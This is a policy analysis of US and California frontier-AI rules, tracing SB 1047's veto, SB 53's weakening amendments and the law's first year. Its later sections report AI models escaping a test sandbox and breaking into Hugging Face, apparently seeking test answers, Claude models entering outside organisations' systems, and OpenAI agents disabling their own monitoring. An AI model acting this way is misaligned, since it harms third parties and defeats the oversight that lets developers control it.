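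On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

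Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police more than two months earlier. Soon afterward, on October 10, the Force told developers to report such incidents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. TRT Haber took this as the start of mandatory accountability, but it mentions no law that would make the demand enforceable. Two days later the Force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

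On December 3 the Force and the signatories agreed on dates. According to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The companies agreed to the auditor deadline, but no legal order requires them to meet it.

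The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act on a broken promise. It can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the Force. But the accord is so vague that no one could show a company had misled the public unless it had done almost nothing to keep its promises.

### What is binding and what becomes public

| Measure | What developers provide | Legal force | What the public can see |
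|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, January 2024 | Training plans, security measures, red-team results | Mandatory under the Defense Production Act | A rough count of companies |
| Proposed rule, September 2024 | The same information, updated quarterly | None, because Commerce never finished it | Reports would have been confidential |
| Framework, August 2026 | Early access to covered models | Voluntary | The order behind it, but not the framework |
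| Terms for Anthropic, July 2026 | Reports of malicious activity, cooperation on future models | Commerce says it can reimpose export controls | Press accounts of a letter |
| Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, board oversight | Voluntary, with no penalties | The one-page text, but not necessarily any audit results |

Executive action was fast. Commerce sent out its survey within three months of Biden's order, whereas oil and mining companies filed their first payment reports fourteen years after Congress required them. In June 2026 BIS took a model off the market in an evening. A government may need some power to act this quickly by executive action when a technology changes so fast.

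It is unclear whether the abandoned 2024 rule would have made the June crisis less chaotic. It would have given BIS a regular channel to Anthropic and a file of its red-team results. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Fable 5 may have fallen below the rule's threshold unless Commerce had lowered it, which the order allowed. Commerce also already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. Officials had some access to its models but no agreed procedure for deciding how to respond when a safeguard failed.

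Confidentiality let developers report six-month plans they would hardly have published, and officials could act on an early warning without making it public. But it also meant that only the executive branch used the reports, and it could stop collecting them whenever a new president lost interest. Factories' emissions reports, by contrast, survived an attempt to weaken them because journalists, states and campaigners were already using the data.

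The auditors may make the accord more durable, since they will have a commercial reason to defend auditing, as accountants did after 1933. But investors can read the financial statements that accountants certify and sue if they are wrong. If the AI auditors report only to boards, a company could let the audits lapse under the next president and few outsiders would notice.

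## California from SB 1047 to SB 53

President Trump was able to end federal reporting of training runs on his own because no statute required it. California wrote its requirements into a statute, though that took two attempts. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have regulated how developers build and release frontier models. Exactly a year later, on September 29, 2025, he signed SB 53, which mostly makes developers publish documents and report incidents. By then, legislators had removed the bill's audit requirements and cut back much of what developers would have to disclose.

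### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. A staff analysis of the bill's June version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), describes what a developer would have had to do at each stage.

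Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would use. Before using or releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, it could not have released the model. From 2028, it would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor.

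SB 1047's shutdown duty applied only to copies of a model under the developer's control. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, recounts that critics still called the duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The theft or escape of a model's weights counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and had to be able to shut off their access.

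A new state Board of Frontier Models would have updated the thresholds and set auditing standards. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk, the attorney general could have sought damages and a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 percent for later violations.

### The fight over SB 1047 and the veto

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (a youth-led group now called Encode) and Economic Security California Action. Nobel laureates and Hollywood actors also backed the bill, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup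 incubator Y Combinator. They argued that liability would stifle small companies, and some warned that developers could go to jail for other people's misuse of a model, a warning Transformer calls misleading. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic won several amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length from Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe,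 and he rejected the claim that California had no role. He concluded that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

According to Transformer, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he gave in to industry pressure. His veto message doesn't show whether this is true, but he later signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute. This suggests that his objection to selecting models by size was not decisive. It probably mattered more that SB 53 had no ban on risky releases, no liability for catastrophes and no duties before training.

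### How the working group's report entered the bill

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the working group whose report provided the rationale for SB 53. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The report, published on June 17, 2025, recommended public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessments. Transformer notes that the report barely discussed legal liability.

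Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, before the report was ready. At first the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, so the vote doesn't measure support for disclosure. Wiener added the disclosure duties on July 8, three weeks after the report appeared.

The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, argued that the bill implemented four of the report's recommendations: published safety protocols, results of pre-release tests, incident reports and wider whistleblower protection. But the law that Newsom signed has a revenue test, although the report had cautioned against using a developer's general size to decide who is covered, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The law also doesn't require audits, though the report had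 called third-party risk assessment essential.

### Three versions in ten weeks

The Assembly's privacy committee considered the bill on July 16 and strengthened it. Staff compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams, and Wiener agreed to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to disclose the capability thresholds they used to decide when a model was dangerous. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to companies with revenue above $100 million a year, a figure from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

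Most of this was gone by the time the bill returned to the committee on September 11. Transformer dates the removal of the audits and the higher revenue test to late August, and Wiener amended the bill again on September 5. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The committee's staff described the bill's approach as "light-touch" in July and "very light-touch" in September, and the analysis for the Assembly floor, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), called it "extremely light-touch".

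| | July 8 text | July 16 amendments | As signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | The same, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Which of their models | All general-purpose models, unless the developer explains an exclusion | The same | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Who can change the scope | Attorney general, from 2027 | The same | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
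| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | In the safety framework and transparency report | In the safety framework |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, independence and any restrictions on them | The same | The extent of their involvement |
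| Largest fine | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the July texts, a company that had trained one model above the threshold had to account for all its general-purpose models (second row of the table). The enacted law applies the threshold to each model separately, so its disclosure duties do not cover a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

The change to the revenue test was less one-sided. Under the July amendments, a company with revenue of $100 million or less had no disclosure duties. The enacted law imposes some duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But the section on fines applies only to large frontier developers, so it provides no penalty for a small one that reports nothing.

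### What developers must do under SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. These are its main duties:

- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal deployment. If the developer makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
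- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A small developer need only give basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
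- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- No frontier developer may retaliate against employees responsible for handling these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

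SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted copy for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for that copy. SB 53 has no such clause, although the attorney general could presumably seek the copy in a lawsuit.

SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because developers must follow their published frameworks and can be fined for breaking the commitments in them. The July text required developers only to "write, implement" and publish the framework, and legislators added "comply with" in September. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had already described this duty as the basis of the bill in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

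This gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to test every model for 30 days before release. The audit requirement, which legislators dropped, was the only provision aimed at vague commitments. Auditors would have had to assess whether a developer had followed its framework and identify any passages too unclear to check.

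### Tests, evaluators and internal models

In July the bill required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to say how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. A transparency report had to state how much access any outside evaluators had to the model and for how long, whether they were independent, and whether the developer had limited what they could say. The July amendments also required the report to give the reasoning behind every decision to release a model.

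The enacted law requires developers to describe how they "approach" these subjects and to summarize the results. The only required disclosure about outside evaluators is the extent of their involvement. A developer could report that one outside firm tested the model for biological risks but omit that the firm had four days and could not publish its findings, even though disclosing those details would not help an attacker.

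Legislators may not have noticed everything that had been removed from the bill. The July amendments had expressly required developers to disclose when a model crosses one of their thresholds, and the analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote still stated that they must. The enacted text requires only a summary of the "results" of risk assessments, which may not include that disclosure.

The case for secrecy was stronger for internal deployment. From an assessment of an unreleased model, rivals could learn what a company is about to launch, and thieves could learn what is worth stealing. Even so, the September amendments kept more secret than that concern required. The state receives only summaries, which are exempt from the public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services' required annual report covers only incidents. Legislators could have required the office to publish anonymous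 totals for internal-use assessments as well.

### Seven words about stolen weights

Under the July text, any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" counted as a critical safety incident. The enacted text adds the condition that it "results in death or bodily injury".

If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, removed the safeguards and used the model quietly, the developer would have had to tell the state within 15 days of discovering the theft under the July wording. The enacted wording does not require it to report the theft until someone is hurt. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may never learn that the injury was connected to the theft.

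Legislators narrowed the other kinds of incident too. The July version of the bill required developers to report losing control of a model if this damaged property. The law now requires a report only if someone is injured or killed, or if the harm is large enough to count as catastrophic, which for property means more than $1 billion. A developer would probably not have to report a model that escaped its control and erased a company's records. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer now has to report it only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Legislators also removed a July requirement to report the first time a model crossed one of its developer's danger thresholds, which would have warned the state before anything went wrong.

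These cuts are the hardest to defend. The working group sensibly advised starting with a narrow definition, but thefts of frontier weights should be too rare to overwhelm the state with reports. Secrecy can't explain the cuts either, because incident reports are exempt from the public records law.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers keeps a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". The stolen weights might themselves count as lost property. But this definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and does not change what the company has to report.

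### The penalties

The July amendments set three levels of fines. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, would cost up to $10,000, and a first offender could avoid the fine by correcting the problem within 30 days. A violation that was either knowing or dangerous would cost up to $100,000. One that was both would cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that.

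The enacted law sets a single maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and gives companies no period to correct mistakes. This was a clear concession for the worst violations, but it raised the maximum for minor ones. Three trade associations complained in September that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, though a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late report.

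### Who asked for the changes

The public record shows that opponents influenced the final text, but it is often unclear which opponent won which change. The committee attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns". According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener described intensive work with stakeholders, including the governor's administration, at the September 11 hearing. Adam Billen of Encode said at the same hearing that the last amendments came out of negotiations with stakeholders and the administration. Newsom's staff therefore helped shape the bill before it reached his desk.

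The best evidence of what industry wanted is a July 12 letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations, quoted in the committee's July analysis. The associations asked legislators to let developers use their existing model cards, with only "a high-level summary of evaluations" and a note of any third-party involvement. The enacted law comes close to that wording. The associations also objected to letting the attorney general redefine who was covered, and legislators removed that power. Finally, they wanted the ban on false statements limited to intentional ones. Legislators compromised by exempting statements made reasonably and in good faith.

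Some of the changes differ from what the letter requested. The associations objected to calling contractors "employees", but suggested a new term that would protect both groups. Legislators instead removed contractors from the bill, so outside testers lost its protection. The associations also argued consistently against singling out developers by size, and their September letter criticized the $500 million test. They did not get the 60 days they wanted for correcting violations.

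It is unclear who got the audits removed. The associations could not have asked for this in their July letter, which they wrote four days before the committee added the audits. Commenters on the working group's draft had already complained that AI auditing lacked standards and qualified firms, and the governor's office or a developer may have raised the same objection privately.

Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, arguing that its definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that detailed reports would help attackers. In its letter, the group also criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

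On August 11 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane presented this as a way to align overlapping rules. It would also have kept much of the information from the public, because the Code, as Transformer points out, does not require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's professed interest in harmonized rules "very disingenuous" and suspected the company simply wanted fewer bills.

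OpenAI got little of what it requested. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaks the federal rules also violates California law. SB 53 gives no similar credit for signing the EU Code or a private agreement with an agency, and developers must still publish a framework and transparency reports. Lehane's letter may have influenced the clause on federal standards, but no document shows that it did.

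Two political groups opposed to AI regulation also started that August, one funded by Meta and the other backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Legislators weakened the bill soon afterward. They may have been worried about campaign money, but the timing alone doesn't show it.

Anthropic supported the final bill. In its letter, it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said that the law would formalize what Anthropic and several competitors already did. It argued that without such a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. The argument is reasonable, and it also suited Anthropic's interests, because a company that already publishes these documents gives up little when the law makes its rivals do the same.

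When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he could not speak for them. Trade association representatives thanked Wiener for the changes but continued to oppose the bill unless he made more. Seven Assembly members voted against it, and the Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

### Whether the cuts were worth it

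The main argument for the cuts is that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not. SB 53's three sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, supported it to the end. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill with audits, but a second veto would have left California with no law on frontier models.

Some of the cuts also improved the bill. The trade associations compared a detailed public account of how a developer protects its weights to a bank publishing the location of its cameras. They also reasonably argued that a developer should be able to replace a published safety measure if it later finds a better one. The enacted law lets developers revise their frameworks if they explain important changes.

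The argument against the cuts is that the state can no longer tell whether developers are keeping their promises. Transformer called what remained more "trust" than "verify", since the state would mostly have to rely on employees and the companies' own incident reports. The attorney general can sue over a false statement or a broken commitment, but first needs a reason to suspect one. Removing contractors made violations harder to detect, because outside testers are among the people most likely to notice that a published claim is wrong.

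Funding is a further problem. The state's Department of Justice had expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review incident reports and enforce the bill, and said it could not do this without new funding. Legislators then made the Office of Emergency Services responsible for the incident reports. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeats the Justice Department's figures but gives no cost estimate for the Office of Emergency Services.

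No audits were due before 2030, so removing them made no difference to the law's first four years. But a fixed deadline would have given auditors a reason to hire and train people, and developers a reason to keep records that an outsider could check. The committee had wanted the deadline partly to create a market for AI audits. The objection that AI auditing was immature was a much better argument for delaying the audits, as the bill already did, than for dropping them.

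SB 53 may still make developers easier to sue. Transformer suggests that judges and juries could use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. If a model caused a disaster after its developer had skipped a test that all its competitors described in their frameworks, the victims' lawyers could cite those frameworks as evidence. Courts could impose some of the liability that the legislature left out.

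## The first year of California's law

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the first official reports on how it is working are not due until 2027. Each year from then on, the Office of Emergency Services must report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on whistleblower disclosures, both in anonymous and aggregated form. The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computer systems. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

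### What developers publish

A published safety framework is weak evidence of the law's effect. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Since January, the attorney general has been able to sue a large developer that publishes no framework or doesn't follow its own.

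The 2025 study of twelve developers' frameworks and Stanford's 2025 transparency scores predate the law, so they can serve as a baseline but can't show whether SB 53 has made any developer more open.

A developer can meet the law's requirement for a transparency report with its usual system card. Anthropic's recent cards include a score from automated tests for misaligned behavior, with lower scores being better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models are getting better at recognizing tests, which makes the lower scores harder to interpret. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests, so other developers' cards need not include a comparable score.

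Some of the most useful disclosures have been voluntary. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for hacking ability, and that the company had paused some internal work with the model until it had better security (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

SB 53 also does little about weak arguments like those METR found in Anthropic's February risk report, because an honest but unconvincing risk assessment probably complies with the law.

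### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals to hack to see what they could do. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

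Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. One flaw in the company's dataset-processing software exposed files containing credentials, and another let the intruder run its own code on a working server. Hugging Face said the only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests.

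The public first heard about the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The announcement came eight days after the last recorded action, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows for a confidential report. But OpenAI's wording suggests that it traced the attack to its models only after investigating, and Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and disclosed it. If Hugging Face had not detected it, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate.

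That same month, Anthropic said its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic also told the state, because incident reports are confidential.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in clearly falls outside three of them.

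| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that injures or kills someone | No. The models entered another company's systems, with no reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No. The damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that injures or kills someone | No. OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injuries |
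| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The break-in involved both, but the definition also requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

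The fourth category excludes behavior in a test designed to elicit it. That exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception of the developer. OpenAI staff also said the models had coordinated with each other on message boards without human involvement. Still, a model that escapes through a software flaw hasn't obviously deceived anyone, so the state's reading is defensible.

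The definition is harder to defend. The 2025 amendments added the injury conditions, and California Assembly staff said the changes limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. A model that can run its own code on a stranger's server could do far more damage with a different goal, and the state would want to know about the first such case before anyone gets hurt. Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

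A later case may fit the fourth category better. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state depends on whether the agents used deception and how much their behavior raised the risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first, and outsiders may never learn what it decided.

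### The attorney general's lawsuit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and IBTimes UK report claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, but neither mentions a claim under SB 53.

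Besides fines, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The older laws allow such orders, but SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. SB 53's fines can be larger, up to $1 million, compared with $2,500 per violation against each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law.

According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told state investigators there had been more than 80. As IBTimes UK notes, this doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents, and the state learned of many of the others only by investigating after a scandal. Under a broader reporting duty, the state could have learned of them earlier.

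OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since July. The complaint uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including the one about disabled monitoring. A developer that volunteers bad news therefore risks a lawsuit that a rival that discloses less might avoid, which is a good argument for making every developer report the same kinds of incident.

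Reporting alone would not prevent such incidents. The complaint describes another escape on September 20, during the training of an unidentified internal model, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

OpenAI had asked for tougher rules in August, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it would not cover an agent that disabled the developer's own monitoring. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal security controls. Quiroz-Gutierrez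 cites an expert who thought the request might also hold back competitors, since OpenAI says its new safeguards have come at "great cost". The monitoring could still be needed even if the request is self-serving, as it may well be.

### Models below the threshold

Every incident-reporting duty in SB 53 also applies only to models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below it, as Kaplan wrote on December 4.

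The statute counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and count as a frontier model. Anthropic's figures apparently include the later stages too, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on Twitter, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). So most of these Claude models probably fall below the statutory line even with later training counted.

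The statute doesn't mention the computing that a developer uses for failed experiments or for generating training data with another model. If this computing doesn't count, a small model could learn a great deal from a much larger one and stay below the threshold.

Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, which seems likely. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, pointed out that Kaplan's statement about "most" models could be true even if the company's most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, exceed that threshold. The table shows how the statute's wording appears to apply to such a developer's other models.

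| Duty or protection | Does it apply to a model below the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Only if the developer chooses to include the model |
| Transparency report at release | No |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Critical safety incident reports | No, the law only encourages them |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes |

Whistleblower protections are wider because their chapter of the law refers to foundation models of any size. A company could not retaliate against a safety employee who told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger from a smaller model, even though it would have no duty to report an incident involving that model. A developer with no model above the threshold would have no duties under any of these provisions. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish training compute, so outsiders can't verify which models it covers.

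McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the compute threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the gap to the law's high bar for harm. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because even if all of OpenAI's models were above 10^26 operations, the first three categories would still have required injuries or enormous damage.

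Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, which would close a different gap by bringing more models under the duties in the table. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly affect its rivals.

Another measure of training might not work much better than compute. Kaplan compared pretraining loss, a raw model's error in predicting text, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have applied to the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability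 tests after training and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Those results come too late for early notice, so it may still have to rely on compute.

SB 53 gives the Department of Technology until January 1, 2027, to recommend changes to the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered and whether anyone else can check.

### Inside the companies

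The July break-in happened during an evaluation and the alleged September escape during training, so a transparency report published at release would have come too late to warn anyone of either. SB 53's regular summaries of risks from internal use could come sooner, but the statute doesn't define "internal use", and a developer might argue that testing an unfinished model doesn't count. Only officials who need to know can read the summaries.

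Anthropic has voluntarily started to publish some information about its internal work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its own risk staff, and to let them report incidents. It could abandon these plans without breaking SB 53, unless it had written them into its safety framework.

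Fuller disclosure has risks. Publishing how one company has sped up its research could help its rivals do the same, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's October assessment. An account of how a model escaped could help attackers as well as defenders until other companies fix the same flaw.

But these reasons justify keeping information only from the public, not from the state. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about it. Additional qualified readers would help interpret it. Confidential reporting to the state also needs some outside check, since car companies left deaths and injuries out of their reports for years without regulators noticing.

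### Proposals to strengthen the law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10 with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the most detailed advice on carrying out SB 53. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report lists decisions California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It recommends building up outside evaluation and ensuring that the government hears about serious incidents.

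The description makes verification sound stronger than it is. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect a developer or order an audit, and Bonta learned about the 80 incidents through an investigation. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar works for Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

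A small specialist staff should be able to sort the reports. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the state would receive 800, or about three per working day, and most would probably need only a quick look.

Newsom had already asked state agencies for proposals in September, after the summer's hacks. On November 18 the governor released their recommendations, which the agencies had drawn up with a panel of outside experts. Several would restore ideas that legislators had dropped from SB 53 or that Newsom had vetoed in SB 1047. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists them:

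- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours to report critical ones instead of 15 days.
- Independent auditors with state licenses would test models.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI.
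- Large developers would have to show that they can shut a model down, and officials could order them to do so in an emergency.

The auditors would work throughout training, development and deployment and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom also told agencies to speed up implementation of two auditing laws signed in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

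Auditors will find it hard to be independent while developers choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. The recommendations therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would remove much of that pressure.

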